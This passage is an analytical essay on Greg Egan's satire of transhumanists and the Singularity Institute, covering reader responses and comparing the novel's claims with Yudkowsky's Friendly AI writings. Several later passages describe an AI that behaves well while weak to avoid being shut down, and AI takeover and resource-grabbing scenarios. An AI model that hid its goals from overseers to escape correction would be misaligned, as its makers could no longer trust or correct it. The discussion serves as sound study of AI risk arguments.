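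This was a reasonable criticism in 2008, when nobody had a design for a seed AI and the claim that each improvement would make the next one easier rested on general arguments. But Egan doesn't argue here that any particular step would fail, such as writing the first program or continuing to improve it. Elsewhere in the interview, he suggests that any mind capable of abstract reasoning could, with enough time, understand whatever a cleverer one understood. His criticism also applies only to people who think the outcome overwhelmingly likely. Someone who gave it one chance in ten would not be hand-waving in the same way and might still want to take precautions. Egan addressed that position in 2011, when he ridiculed the use of small probabilities to tell people where to donate.

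In one respect Egan was kinder in the interview than in the novel, since he presents the seed AI enthusiasts he describes to Blackford as sincere. On the blog, the worst he says about transhumanists is that they are odious, deranged or out of touch with reality. He doesn't accuse anyone there of taking money under false pretences. The Bootstrap Project's padded salaries are fictional, and his statements about real people don't support reading them as a charge against the Singularity Institute.

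At the end of the interview, Blackford invited Egan to leave readers with a thought, and Egan jokingly told them to keep using bad software, "or the AI overlord will eat your children."

### What he shares with the people he mocks

Blackford, who thought he might count as a very conservative transhumanist, remembered Egan as arguing from a worldview "very close to mine". If a transhumanist is anyone who wants to use technology to improve human abilities, Egan would probably count as one too.

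Egan told *Aurealis* that the most important insight of scientific materialism was that the mind arises from natural, material processes like everything else. But he has no patience with people who conclude that the self is an illusion. He says that finding out we were badly wrong about what a thing is like doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

From this he infers that software can be conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could be. When Carlos Pavón raised the subject in *The Way Things Are* (1998), Egan replied that Penrose had misled himself by comparing the most primitive computers with the most sophisticated brains. He thought a computer with the same built-in tools, flexibility and breadth of education as a human being would be just as conscious, although giving it all that might take a century or more.

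He also expects uploading in the very long run. In *Virtual Worlds and Imagined Futures* (2009), an interview with David Conyers, he said it might be absurd to imagine people travelling between the stars as pure data in a hundred years. But he found it equally absurd to think humanity could flourish for ten thousand years without doing anything to make people as robust and flexible as uploading would. He thought the only reason not to upload in that time would be if someone had found something better.

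Egan comes close here to the reasoning he criticises in transhumanists. He starts from something physics allows and people want, and concludes that they will probably get it. His conclusion is safer because he allows ten thousand years and accepts any substitute that works as well. Over that time, a difficulty that takes fifty or even five hundred years to solve hardly matters. Churchland has a few years at most, so one such difficulty would ruin his plan.

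Egan also has no sentimental attachment to death or the human body. Conyers asked whether readers could care about characters who had left human frailty behind. Egan told him to think of someone who had moved from a country with endemic violence, high infant mortality and no treatment for dozens of diseases to one that had solved those problems. If you asked that person whether they missed their "precious human frailty", Egan said, "they'd just laugh". He doubts that anyone will ever be literally immortal, but he sees nothing strange in a sturdier body or a backup copy of one's mind.

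He disagrees with the transhumanists about what the technology is for. He told Conyers that he hates the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become alien and incomprehensible. He would rather stress what people in every era have in common. Decent people have always wanted less violence, poverty and disease, and better lives for their descendants, and technology has always helped them get these things. On this view, uploading would be a very late addition to a list that already includes vaccines and clean water, rather than the moment when history starts to matter.

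Egan told O'Keeffe in 1998 that when he writes about the far future, he doesn't pretend that disease, poverty, war and racism will last for ten thousand years. But he added that these "temporary" problems are enormously important to people alive today, so he was returning to the near future in his fiction. A few years later he gave up most of his writing time to help refugees in detention. His email correspondent also thought the problems were temporary, but concluded that everyone clever should drop them and work on uploading.

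### Suffering in software

For at least a decade before *Zendegi*, Egan had worried that conscious software could suffer. In the 1998 interview with O'Keeffe, he said he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist in his lifetime, and that it might begin with something as modest as a complete simulation of a lizard. People could create it without realising and cause it a great deal of suffering. He imagined laboratories replacing animal experiments with computer simulations, some of which would be in as much pain as any lab rat. He thought this was a very long way off, but a serious issue.

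He later decided that he had ignored the problem in his own best-known book. Characters in *Permutation City* create an artificial universe, the Autoverse, and let intelligent life evolve in it from micro-organisms. In *The Dust Theory*, a Q&A about the novel that he put on his website in 2007, Egan names this as what he regrets most. He had treated it as an ordinary science fiction idea, and only saw some years later that anyone who really did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". Evolving minds from microbes means that billions of sentient creatures must struggle and die along the way. Our own ancestors went through this, he writes, but that gives us no right to inflict it on anyone else.

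Egan thought people might soon try in earnest to evolve an artificial intelligence. He had no objection to programmers evolving small programs for simple tasks. But he thought it would be an abomination to "breed", test and kill millions of sentient programs to get an intelligent one, and that the first AI made that way "would have every right to despise its creators".

Egan turned the idea into a story, "Crystal Nights", which the magazine *Interzone* published in 2008. Its main character, Daniel Cliff, is a rich technology entrepreneur who wants to create human-level AI through a carefully controlled evolutionary process. In Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of reviews, Kimberley Lundstrom compares the story to *Frankenstein*. Cliff is an earlier version of the rich men in *Zendegi*. Unlike Churchland, who wastes a fortune, he succeeds, though the result is not what he expected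 and the project harms the creatures he breeds.

Egan worried that people would mistreat conscious software, while the Singularity Institute worried mainly about the harm a badly designed machine would do to people. His worry requires fewer assumptions, because a conscious lizard in a badly run experiment would be enough, even if no machine ever improved itself or took over the world. Anyone who agrees with Egan that software can be conscious, as most transhumanists do, has reason to take the danger seriously whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion. Telling when the danger has begun is hard, and Egan told O'Keeffe that persuading some people a simulated lizard is conscious could be as difficult as persuading them that animals are.

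Shortly before *Zendegi* came out, Egan gave an interview to the website Keeping the Door, which io9 excerpted in *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*. He was less definite about dates than he had been in 1998. He said that people were so far from creating conscious software of any kind that it was hard to know which prospects were realistic and which were fantasy. He hoped that when they did begin to make progress, they would "proceed slowly and carefully".

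He also pointed out that the conscious software in his near-future stories usually consists of direct copies of human minds, so people are moving out of their bodies rather than creating a new form of intelligence from scratch. He thought creating a new kind of mind that was "happy with its own place in the world" would be incredibly daunting. Yudkowsky would have agreed, since he had founded an institute to work on a very similar problem. But Yudkowsky thought others would build such a mind whether or not it was safe, while Egan saw no reason to hurry.

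Nasim's regret over Virtual Martin at the end of *Zendegi* comes from the same line of thought.

### Remarks on chatbots

Egan's more recent public comments on AI are brief and mostly scornful. On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, which he last revised in April 2026, he asks visitors not to send him things for feedback, including fiction, scientific "(or unscientific)" theories and "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots". On Mastodon, he pointed his followers to the free first chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies sell many AI products on false promises. He has also put conversational AI into his fiction, notably in the 2024 story "Death and the Gorgon", where police officers use an AI assistant.

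Egan's irritation with chatbots and his interest in a book about overselling fit what he said in 2008 about people who confuse wishes with forecasts. But someone can be tired of machine-written text and still think machines will one day design their own successors, so these remarks are poor evidence of what he now thinks about seed AI.

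## How rationalists and other readers responded

Many rationalists heard about the satire before reading the novel, through a review excerpted on LessWrong in 2010 under the title *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*. The reviewer found the satire "a bit feeble" and thought it would hardly hurt its targets, because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock them well. The reviewer also thought Egan had always struggled with characters whose views he doesn't share, who come out as "puppets or strawmen".

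The complaint that Egan writes strawmen predates *Zendegi*. In 2007 a blogger wrote of *Teranesia* and Egan's other near-future fiction that his reasonable characters all think alike, and that he lumps the unreasonable ones together, even postmodernists and the fundamentalist Christians who would despise them. This criticism fits Churchland and Esch well enough. It fits the rest of *Zendegi* less well, because Nasim's opponents have quite different reasons for opposing her, and the activist who asks where her games are leading turns out to have a point.

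### The LessWrong thread

Nobody in the thread sounds hurt by the satire. One reader found it funny that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had "ended up as the bad guys", since *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* had probably helped to inspire its founders, and concluded that Egan had partly made "his own monster". Another reader couldn't see how the novels had inspired them, having noticed at the time that the books contain hardly any artificial intelligence. The reply was that the Institute got its ideas about AI from Vinge, but that Egan had portrayed a society of software people as an ordinary place where life goes on, showing "how the place where SIAI wants to go can be inhabitable". This is a fair description of Egan's influence, and close to Yudkowsky's own reason for recommending *Diaspora*.

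Someone then asked, with a smiley, whether science fiction hadn't influenced another movement too. Readers guessed Scientology and Ayn Rand's Objectivism, and one listed philosophers whose pupils had governed badly, beginning with Socrates and the Thirty Tyrants of Athens. Others discussed the reviewer's description of Yudkowsky as Egan's biggest fan. One pointed out that Egan might be Yudkowsky's favorite writer even if other people like Egan more. Another replied that whoever likes something the most has probably overestimated it.

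A reader who knew the whole novel called the portrait "very partial", since Caplan is the Bootstrap Project's rival, and found it more flattering than insulting. This reader wouldn't have taken it personally and doubted that Yudkowsky would. Yudkowsky does not seem to have responded publicly to the novel. Another LessWrong member, who had read all of Egan before discovering the site and had recently read *Zendegi*, did not at first connect the novel with LessWrong.

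The most considered reply came from a commenter who had read the book and was puzzled by it. Egan seemed to this reader to be calling the Institute's supporters crazy while also warning that building AI out of brain scans is morally dangerous and could go horribly wrong. The commenter wrote that such worries were part of what drew clever people to the Institute's cause, so Egan was bashing a group that already shared his fears.

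The commenter's explanation was that Egan had a "far mode" view of Overcoming Bias. Hanson used the phrase on that blog for the simple, abstract way people think about distant things, in contrast to the detail in which they think about close ones. From far away, a group can look "homogenous, selfish, and highly competent". That describes Caplan, a millionaire with a cryonics policy (a contract to have his body frozen in the hope of later revival), a huge appetite for risk and no trouble getting things done. The rationalists the commenter knew, however, struggled to write a few meaningful pages a day. The commenter thought that if Egan had phoned some of them or come to a meetup, he would have found that they mostly agreed, "but the phone call didn't happen and now the book is published."

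This is partly right. Egan had admitted that his knowledge of transhumanism came mostly from the media and from whatever blogs he came across. But in April 2008 he had argued at length with well-known transhumanists on Blackford's blog, and that didn't improve his opinion of them, so a phone call probably wouldn't have either. The commenter also overstated how much Egan and the Institute agreed. Egan worried about harm to the proxy, while the Institute worried mainly about harm to people, so he could take the first danger seriously and still laugh at the second.

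Some members thought Egan might be right. One wouldn't have bet money on a godlike intelligence that bootstraps itself. Members also argued over Egan's view that humans could understand any alien, given time and a large enough notebook. Another member wondered whether Egan knew how seriously people on the site took these things. This member thought that a plain factual account of the community's beliefs could pass for science fiction, and that reviewers would call it exaggerated.

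The example readers had in mind was a post by a member called Roko, which described how a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky had deleted the post, and some readers found the deletion stranger than the post itself. One reader had recently considered writing a story set after an apocalypse, in which people search for the deleted post because they believe it holds the key to defeating a tyrannical machine. Another offered a plot set in 4110, when archaeologists on Mars recover the last transmission from Earth. It shows a terrified man under attack by a Singularity Institute assault team, and the archaeologists learn that the ancients wrecked their civilisation over Roko's idea. The plot's moral was that the real risk is taking "mere ideas" too seriously. A third member admitted that, looking back, every such daydream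 they had had of war over a cherished cause was a symptom of getting carried away.

These jokes are more uncomfortably accurate than most of Egan's, and they support the reviewer's remark about mimicry, since the people who made them knew the material as insiders. Readers of the site had enjoyed Egan's mockery before. One of its most popular comments quoted a line from his story "Crystal Nights", in which a character says that the modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God just in case, is "sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible".

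### The argument under Hanson's post

Hanson, whose blog Egan had renamed Overpowering Falsehood, also wrote a post about the novel. Much of the discussion in the comments was about whether he or Yudkowsky was smarter, which resembled Egan's introduction of Caplan as a man who answers a puzzled look by announcing his IQ. One commenter said that Yudkowsky's claims about his own IQ rested on no reputable test and that Hanson's work was obviously better. Another listed Hanson's achievements and credited Yudkowsky with Harry Potter fan fiction.

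One commenter held that wealth should not decide who gets to "transcend", or become more than human, and considered the moral case for this airtight. Another asked what would happen once people could multiply at will. If two people with equal fortunes divided them among their descendants, and one had made 4,000 descendants and the other two, anyone who thinks luck of birth should not determine wealth would have to take from the two and give to the 4,000. The first commenter replied that this was about welfare for copies, when the question had been whether people could afford the upgrades at all.

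The novel is more relevant to that question than either of them noticed. Rich men try to buy early access to the technology, and Martin gets a proxy only because one of them pays for it. Egan doesn't propose a rule for sharing the technology, but he shows that without one the rich would get it first.

One reader, who admitted to knowing nothing about Egan, was tired of fantasy novels in which only villains want immortality or power. This reader thought authors wrote them so that readers could visit a strange world and come home "completely smug" about what they already believed. That description fits many books, but not Egan's, whose characters often live contentedly as software. Another commenter had once abandoned an Egan book in disgust at a conspiracy theory in it. Years later, someone explained that a character considers the theory briefly and that the theory is false.

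### Reviewers outside the quarrel

Professional reviewers had less to say about the Bootstrap Project, mainly because they focused on the novel's revolution and dying father. PopMatters, an online culture magazine, praised Egan for taking science fiction into the "street demos and sitting rooms of near-future Tehran". The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the book a "provocative near-future tale" and summarized it as the story of Martin, Nasim and the activists who accuse her of enslaving conscious beings. In *Locus*, Letson was drawn to the two leads as misfits, one an expatriate and the other an exile. Hibbert, who wrote for libertarians, found the political plot more interesting than the artificial minds this time.

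Reviewers disagreed sharply about the characters. In *SFX* magazine, Ned Beauman called the novel a "tepid meditation on fatherhood and Middle Eastern democracy". The reviewer quoted on LessWrong agreed and added that Egan's characterisation was too weak to carry the story he wanted to tell. Gizmodo's reviewer praised "crystal-clear characterizations of people who are all fundamentally good, decent people", and found the ending tragic in the old-fashioned, cleansing sense. Since "fundamentally good, decent" doesn't describe Churchland, or Caplan when he first appears, the Gizmodo reviewer evidently took the book to be about Martin, Nasim and the people close to them, as most readers outside the rationalist blogs would.

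Miller, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, paid the satire more attention. Miller wrote that Egan "consistently pokes fun" at the Bootstrap Project, and thought the novel was fairly negative about both attempts at immortality and reaching a singularity through artificial intelligence. The review lists a few places where Egan preaches: a sentence in favour of vegetarianism, another about Australia's immigration detention camps, and a third about officials who refuse to recognise atheism. The list doesn't include the scenes about transhumanists, which Miller, who had no stake in the matter, took as ordinary comedy. Miller thought the novel as a whole was far from a shrill attack on science.

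Miller compared Egan's turn towards the present with that of William Gibson, who made his name with novels about cyberspace and later wrote about the contemporary world. Sauve called *Zendegi* a "pessimistic contradiction of previous Egan novels", though it contradicts them only about how soon and how easily anyone could copy a mind.

### Later admirers

More than a decade after publication, a member of a forum unfriendly to rationalists posted five of the satirical scenes in order, from Caplan at the door to the orphan in space academy, and the others were delighted. One said the passages expressed their own feelings about AI better than they could have, and couldn't believe they had missed the book for so long. Someone immediately joked that Mike's plan for shortening Proust could also make comedies more efficient by removing the jokes.

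One member called the scenes "prescient" because Egan wrote them before Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had won over the physicist Max Tegmark, and before Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had taken up the cause. In 2010, a billionaire who gave everything to such a project was a comic exaggeration. Rich and eminent people did later come round to ideas like Churchland's, but this shows only that Egan was right about who would find them persuasive. Hawking's agreement doesn't make an idea foolish, and readers who already laughed at rationalists didn't need the novel to convince them.

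The forum also supposed that rationalists must have been badly hurt, as if William Gibson had stabbed them, but the 2010 thread gives no sign of it. The rationalists' joke about the monster was unknowingly echoed by one forum member, who thought that much of what obsesses rationalists is an overly serious version of ideas Egan had put into novels thirty years earlier.

### "Death and the Gorgon"

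Egan returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon", a story in the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's*, where the satire takes up much more of the text than it does in *Zendegi*. Beth, the sheriff of a small Colorado town, investigates a cave-in at an old mine that has destroyed a cryonics vault and thawed about a hundred frozen heads. The collapse doesn't look natural, but nobody has an obvious motive for destroying the heads, and it's unclear whether doing so counts as killing, since the people were already dead.

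Beth interviews relatives and learns that many of the dead had won a lottery run by Optimized Giving, or OG, a charity concerned with risks to the future of humanity. Only the terminally ill could enter, and the prize was free freezing. She and a colleague at the FBI come to suspect that the winners had earned their prizes by committing murders for organised crime, since dying people who expect to wake up in a better century have little reason to fear prison. Another gang had destroyed the vault in revenge.

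Beth's deputy, Ken, has fallen for Sherlock, an AI assistant the department is trying out. They trade puns, and Sherlock composes a rap about how they would take a bullet for each other, which Beth declines to hear. In the climax, Ken goes undercover as a potential lottery winner who calls himself DarkCardinal, with Sherlock feeding him his lines. His contact at OG hands him a vial, says it holds a deadly virus, and asks him to inject it to prove his loyalty. Sherlock advises that DarkCardinal would think about it for a while and then go ahead, and Ken puts the needle in.

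The fullest response is *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, a LessWrong essay by someone who "can't credibly claim" not to belong to the subculture being satirized. The essayist identifies OG as the longtermist wing of effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and the longtermists among them prioritize the very distant future. Many of them had entered the movement through the rationalist blogs.

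The essayist grants that Egan knew his subject. Beth notices that OG spends nothing on climate change because it doesn't see it as a threat to humanity's existence. The essayist accepts that this is true of the real movement. Forums in the story mix sound lessons about fallacies with estimates that their members have "plucked out of the air", an obvious allusion to LessWrong. The murders also have a loose parallel, though no effective altruist organisation arranged a killing. Such organisations took money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out to get rich so that he could give to causes like theirs, and whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was a fraud. The essayist reads the lottery as a comment on people who let the end justify the means, and agrees that some in the movement do.

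One of the story's jabs is less accurate. A professor who studies people who have left OG says that it equates any delay in spreading through the universe at nearly the speed of light with murdering everyone who will now never exist. The essayist calls this a somewhat uncharitable summary of Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", and it also omits the paper's conclusion. Bostrom did calculate an enormous loss from delay, but he argued that making sure humanity survives to settle the stars matters far more than getting there sooner.

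The essayist's main complaint is that Egan dismisses ideas without arguing against them. A bright teenager called Anna gets drawn into forums where people discuss machines that conquer the world, the possibility that the universe is a simulation, and aliens who wipe out humanity because it failed to colonise the galaxy in time. The narrator calls these stale clichés from old science fiction, and says Anna could have enjoyed taking them apart if peer pressure and slogans hadn't worn her down. Two of them come from published arguments, the simulation from Bostrom and the aliens from Hanson, who therefore has a part in both of Egan's satires. The narrator doesn't take any of the ideas apart either, and the essayist objects that claiming there is a good answer to Bostrom's and Hanson's arguments is different from giving one.

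This is a fair criticism of the passage, though a short story has little room for a rebuttal of Bostrom, and the essayist concedes that satire may be the wrong place for one. The essayist prefers the moment when Beth compares OG's belief that it controls the happiness of the next trillion years to a child's daydream of beating the speed of light by twirling a rope millions of miles long. A big swing at the near end does not guarantee a big effect at the far end, and a charity that claims otherwise should explain how its work would have that effect. A commenter on the essay used this comparison to defend Beth. On this reading, she says that nobody can now do anything about dangerous AI or about the universe being a simulation, but she doesn't rule out either, and so Egan spends his longer arguments on cryonics and chatbots, which people are already buying.

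That is a stronger position than outright dismissal, but it is hard to reconcile with the story's ending. In the last line, Beth talks about the struggle to make computers good enough to help catch "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent", where "they" means the computers. The essayist asks why Egan ends by criticizing a fraudulent cult for believing that AI might become very powerful, when he could have criticized it for so much else. Egan's own stories include artificial minds that turn against their makers' purposes, and citizens of *Diaspora* who live at 800 times human speed. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures don't prove that the risk is real, but they do show that people who believe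 in it aren't necessarily cranks, which is enough to support the essayist's point.

Readers also argued about Sherlock. The essayist found its failure realistic for a language model of about GPT-4's level. Asked to predict what DarkCardinal would say, it would continue the character without accounting for the real man holding the needle. Another reader expected that a good model, told about the disguise and asked whether to inject, would answer that the cultist would do it but Ken must not. If asked only what the cultist would do, the model would leave out the warning. A third compared this to asking whether a follower of Jim Jones would have drunk the poison at Jonestown in 1978. Anyone who knows the history would say yes, and doing so would not make them a bad friend. These readers blamed the way Ken set up the conversation. Egan would probably not object, because Beth blames herself for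 letting Ken go on thinking that Sherlock was looking out for him.

### Why so hostile?

Egan and his readers on LessWrong both believe that minds are computations, that software can be conscious and that living much longer would be good. The essayist was therefore puzzled that Egan didn't regard these readers "more coolly", as people with the same interests who had reached somewhat different conclusions. Egan seemed to assume that the dislike was mutual. When someone on Twitter said it was funny that the LessWrong crowd liked his books, he answered that some of them still liked the "early, funny ones", which "predate the cult". The essayist replied that some of them also liked the later ones, including this story.

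Commenters offered many theories about Egan's motives, nearly all of them guesses. A popular one was that his admirers embarrassed him. The commenter who wrote at length about *Zendegi* in 2010 thought he was trying to distance himself from people he had inspired, in case things went badly for them. Under the essay on the "Gorgon", one fan said that Egan and the novelist Charles Stross had a Jungian shadow made up of their own biggest fans, and another thought that science fiction writers routinely have to distance themselves from crazy ideas. But Egan had told Blackford that being an icon to transhumanists didn't bother him. He might have said that even if he was embarrassed, but nobody produced evidence that he was.

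The pseudonymous LessWrong regular Gwern attributed the quarrel to the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's term for the way close neighbours fight more bitterly than strangers. The term suits the tone of the quarrel but suits its content less well, since the parties disagree about something as large as whether a machine might take over the world.

Another reader thought Egan was following the ordinary course of a science fiction career, in which writers begin with grand futures and later turn to commenting on their own society, partly because they get older and partly because literary people think more highly of it. The essayist objected that Egan hadn't done this. *Dichronauts* (2017) and *The Book of All Skies* (2021) take place in worlds with a different geometry, and *Scale* (2023) has different physics. But the essayist conceded half the point, because as far as they knew none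 of the recent novels contained uploads, immortality, artificial minds or a civilisation among the stars. Egan still speculated wildly, but seemed to have given up the kind of speculation that transhumanists like.

One commenter thought the needs of the plot might explain much of the portrayal, since a group that hires dying assassins makes a better story than one that raises money, buys mosquito nets and saves a million people from malaria. That could explain why OG has to be criminal, but not why Egan chose this group to make criminals of, or why he had said much the same about transhumanists in a comment thread, where he didn't need a plot.

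Gwern also had a harsher theory, that Egan is rigid in the way mathematical cranks are. He cited a page on Egan's website where Egan complained that Google's information panel had put a photograph of an engineering professor with the same name beside the novelist's biography. Egan found it "laughable" that Google would ever use its AI to make sense of information on the web. Gwern thought this showed that Egan couldn't grasp that a search engine is supposed to return whatever it can find. Another member pointed out that Egan was complaining about the panel, which combined facts about two people as though they were one, and that anybody might be annoyed by that. Egan was right about the panel. His prediction was wrong, as his defender in the thread agreed, because Google's Gemini can make sense of web pages. But overconfident forecasts, which some rationalists have also made, are much more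 common than crankery.

The political explanations are better supported. Gwern suggested that Egan resents anything that distracts from causes such as the treatment of refugees and of Iran. Another commenter thought that Egan disliked the billionaires who back AI and had therefore persuaded himself that it must be a scam, partly because, as a mathematician, he found its reliance on brute force distasteful. The second half of that theory is a guess about his thinking. But Egan had complained in 2008 that many prominent transhumanists opposed equality, and he had given up years of writing to help refugees. One commenter reread the old interview with Blackford and concluded that Egan's hostility was partly intellectual disagreement and partly dislike of the movement's attitudes and politics. This is the only theory that Egan has largely confirmed.

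The comments under the essay also included an example of what Egan might dislike. In "Orphanogenesis", the opening of *Diaspora*, a new mind comes to life inside a computer. An admirer described reading it aloud to ChatGPT "to help her understand herself". The essayist answered that this was exactly what Egan was reacting to: enthusiasts who assume that a program is a person because it talks. A third reader called that close to a strawman. This reader's instinct was that language models aren't people, but the reader argued that they converse as well as some humans do, and that if we can dismiss this so easily, we could keep dismissing it when a machine really was a person.

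Egan had voiced the same worry in 1998, about a simulated lizard. In "Death and the Gorgon", Ken makes the opposite mistake of seeing a friend where there isn't one, which leads to a needle in his arm.

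## How accurately the satire states the Singularity Institute's views

By 2010 anyone could read online what the Singularity Institute wanted to build and why. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out Yudkowsky's theory, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised the part about what goals the machine should have. In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a chapter on the dangers of AI for an academic book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and in 2010 he and several colleagues wrote a short overview for newcomers. Egan could have taken the Bootstrap Project's machine from these works. But Yudkowsky had spent most of the decade attacking the argument that Egan gives the project's spokesman, Esch.

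| Claim in the novel | The Institute's position up to 2010 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An AI designs a better successor, which designs a better one still | A seed AI improves its own design, including the parts that do the improving | Accurate |
| It gains godlike power within weeks or hours | Yudkowsky thought so in 2001; by 2010 he and his colleagues wrote that the explosion "may be sudden" | Accurate for 2001, overstated for 2010 |
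| Each successor is kinder than the last "by definition" | Kindness doesn't come with intelligence, so designers have to build it in | Wrong |
| Americans must build the machine before an enemy does | Careful people must build it before careless ones do | Close, but with a different rival |
| It will take the solar system apart to make a computer | A Friendly machine might manage all the matter within human reach, with people's consent | Half right |
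| Nobody can stop it, and it will end well | AI is hard to stop, but how it ends depends on what people do | Half right |

### Speed, power and rivals

Esch promises a machine within five years, but Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so they couldn't have much confidence that one would arrive in the next few decades, though they couldn't rule it out. They were also more cautious than Yudkowsky had been in 2001 about how quickly AI would improve. They wrote that better AI would help researchers, human or artificial, make further improvements, but that the easiest improvements would come first and later ones might be harder. They still expected the process to be fast, partly because by the time someone wrote the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run a great many copies of it.

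Churchland's promise to take the solar system apart is a stranger case. He takes the project he has heard about for heaven, but the Institute used almost the same picture to illustrate a disaster. In 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, exterminating humanity in the process. In 2004 he imagined one that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces because its makers had trained it to make people smile.

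Egan was more accurate about power. Yudkowsky thought that the first self-improving machine would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical control of the world, and that a Friendly one might use it to act as a kind of operating system for all matter. He knew this sounded like tyranny, but argued that people distrust concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that a machine without that tendency could hold the same power without behaving like a dictator. That might be true of a well-designed machine, but it offers little reassurance to people who doubt that the machine would be designed well.

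Yudkowsky also summed up what a Friendly machine would do as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The important difference from Churchland's promises is the word "involuntary", which means that Yudkowsky's machine would let people die if they wanted to. Churchland very much doesn't want to die, and he never considers that someone else might.

Churchland's fear of Al Qaeda misstates the race because he assumes that a machine will share its builder's morals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky argued that without a technical solution, a designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". On this view Al Qaeda couldn't build a despot that enforced its religion, because it wouldn't know how to give a superintelligence that goal or any other particular goal. It would more likely get something like the smiley faces, and so would a well-meaning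 American company. Yudkowsky wanted his own group to finish "before anyone else throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement". He thought careless builders would gain an advantage over time, since faster computers make it easier to stumble on a working AI by trial and error but don't help at all with making it Friendly.

Finally, Esch thinks he knows how the intelligence explosion will turn out. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they didn't see it as their job to predict whether it would go well or badly, since trying to change the outcome would be pointless if it were already fixed. They were much more confident that a superintelligent machine would be powerful than that it would be benevolent.

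Egan may have taken the confident tone from other futurists, especially Ray Kurzweil, who had written cheerfully about the approaching Singularity for years. A LessWrong member complained that academics often couldn't tell the Institute from Kurzweil's ventures. The Institute was partly to blame, because it had founded its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in cooperation with him.

### Why a cleverer machine need not be kinder

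The interviewer Bello asks Esch how anyone can be sure that the machine will be benign. That was the question Yudkowsky's institute worked on, and he thought almost everyone else in the field was ignoring it.

Yudkowsky hadn't always thought so. He later told readers of Overcoming Bias that as a young man he had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and then do it. A participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong discussion from December 2025, remarks that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger in 2000, when he co-founded the Institute. So Esch is a fair caricature of Yudkowsky at twenty. From 2001, Yudkowsky argued roughly as follows.

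Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that achieve a goal. It doesn't determine the goal. In the chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky mocked people who overlook this by imagining someone who reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. That follows only if baking them is one of the machine's goals. Churchland makes the same mistake when he hears that the machine could abolish death and concludes that it will.

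A machine could be dangerous without hating people, because nearly any large goal requires energy and materials that people also need. The 2010 overview gives the example of an AI that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own, leaving none to support human life. Such an AI might also behave well while it was weak, because it would understand that its makers would otherwise shut it down. Its good behaviour in the laboratory would then be little evidence that it was safe.

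Since restraints won't hold a machine that can rewrite itself, it has to want the right things from the start. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought it would then go on wanting them, and they explained this with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed and can see what the pill would lead to. In the same way, an AI that wants people to flourish won't design a successor that wants something else, as long as it can correctly foresee the effects of its changes.

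But the Gandhi argument works just as well for bad goals. An AI whose goal was to make smiley faces would refuse a change that made it care about people. The series of machines that Esch describes would therefore pass on the first machine's goals, including any mistakes its makers had made, and each generation would pursue those goals more effectively. Esch expects the later machines to correct such mistakes, but on the Institute's account their goals would usually give them no reason to.

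Even an AI with good intentions could damage its goals by accident. The overview mentions a million successive changes to the code, none of which can be allowed to have catastrophic effects. A calculation not in the overview shows how demanding this is. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of getting through all million safely is only about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred million.

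Ordinary testing can't establish a figure like that, so the Institute hoped for something more like mathematical proof. It wanted a guarantee about what the AI was trying to do that would survive every rewrite, but it didn't expect to prove that the AI would succeed at everything it tried. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, couldn't show that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but might show that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones.

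Choosing the AI's goal is difficult because people's values are too complicated to write down, and a fixed list would preserve the errors of whoever wrote it. In the overview's example, an AI programmed with the accepted morals of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky proposed a different approach in 2004, using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat all of humanity like Fred and work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

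The machine would act where those improved wishes agreed and leave matters open where they didn't. It would need much wider agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If our wishes proved too chaotic for the machine to work out, the attempt was supposed to "fail visibly and safely".

The story about Gandhi is open to doubt because it assumes a mind with definite goals that it can inspect. People, the only intelligent designers we know well, often have muddled goals and change them unintentionally. An AI might be just as muddled. But this doesn't help Esch's argument, because goals that drift won't necessarily drift towards kindness.

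Yudkowsky comes close to Esch in one passage of *Creating Friendly AI*. He describes an ideal machine that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was, and would redesign itself if someone later found a better theory of Friendliness. If anyone built such a machine, each version might really be more benign than the one before. But Yudkowsky presented it as a standard of perfection, and in the same work he called programmer error "nearly certain". Esch turns what the Institute hoped to achieve into a definition.

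### What is left of the joke

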